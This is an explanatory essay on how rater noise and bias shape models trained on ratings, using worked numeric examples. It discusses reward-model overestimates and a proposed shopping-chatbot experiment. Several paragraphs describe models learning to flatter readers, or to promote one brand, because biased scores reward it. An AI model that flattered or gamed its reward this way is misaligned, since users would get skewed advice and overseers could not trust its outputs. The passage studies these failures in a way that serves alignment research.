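Suppose a treatment helps 90% of patients and harms 10%, and that each patient helped counts as 1 point and each patient harmed as −3. The treatment's average value is 0.6, and a safer treatment is always worth 0.3. Raters see what happened to each patient. If some rate the treatment −1 when it harms a patient and others rate it −5, but these ratings average −3, a model trained on the scores still learns to recommend the first treatment. If seeing the harm upsets raters so much that they give −7 on average, the first treatment's average score falls to 0.2 and the model learns to recommend the safer one.

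Training on ratings is less sensitive than imitation to one kind of error. If raters take a point off every answer to a question, the same answer still scores highest. A student trained to predict the scores would learn the error, but one trained only to find the highest-scoring answer need not be affected.

A bias towards some answers can do more harm when people rate answers than when they write them. If 10% of the writers' answers flatter the reader, a model trained to imitate them flatters 10% of the time. If raters score flattering answers even slightly higher than otherwise equally good ones, a model that fully maximizes its score flatters every time. RLHF usually limits this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Gao points out that the same penalty discourages the model from correcting its overconfidence.

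Random errors can also matter more when there are many answers to choose from. Suppose one answer is 1 point better than 100 others, and each answer is rated once, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The best answer gets the highest rating only about 8% of the time, because at least one worse answer is usually overrated by enough to beat it. With 25 independent ratings of each answer, the best one gets the highest average about 99% of the time. The errors therefore average out if there are enough ratings of the answers the model might give.

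That condition is hard to meet, because a model in training keeps writing new answers. Developers therefore often train a reward model to predict people's scores, but its predictions can be made up too. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. A reward model increasingly gave unfamiliar answers high scores, right or wrong, if all the unfamiliar answers in its training were correct, and low scores if they were all incorrect. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates in later training, presumably because the language model learns to produce answers that score too high and avoid those that score too low. Reward models designed to avoid overestimates led to more factual biographies and plot summaries.

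Liang and colleagues give a reason for more optimism about hindsight. The simulator that produces the outcome isn't given the chatbot's words, so the chatbot can't directly bias the outcome through what it says. Even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, training doesn't reward the chatbot for making it more wrong. But this only rules out manipulation. If the simulator always overstates one laptop's battery life, customers who buy that laptop will seem more satisfied than they really would be, and the chatbot will learn to recommend it.

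Researchers could adapt the shopping experiment to measure the difference. In one training run, they could reverse the outcomes of a random 20% of purchases. In another, they could reverse the same number, but always in favour of one brand. If a rater's mistakes average out under optimization as they do under imitation, the chatbot from the first run should need more ratings but still give good advice, and only the chatbot from the second should learn to promote that brand.
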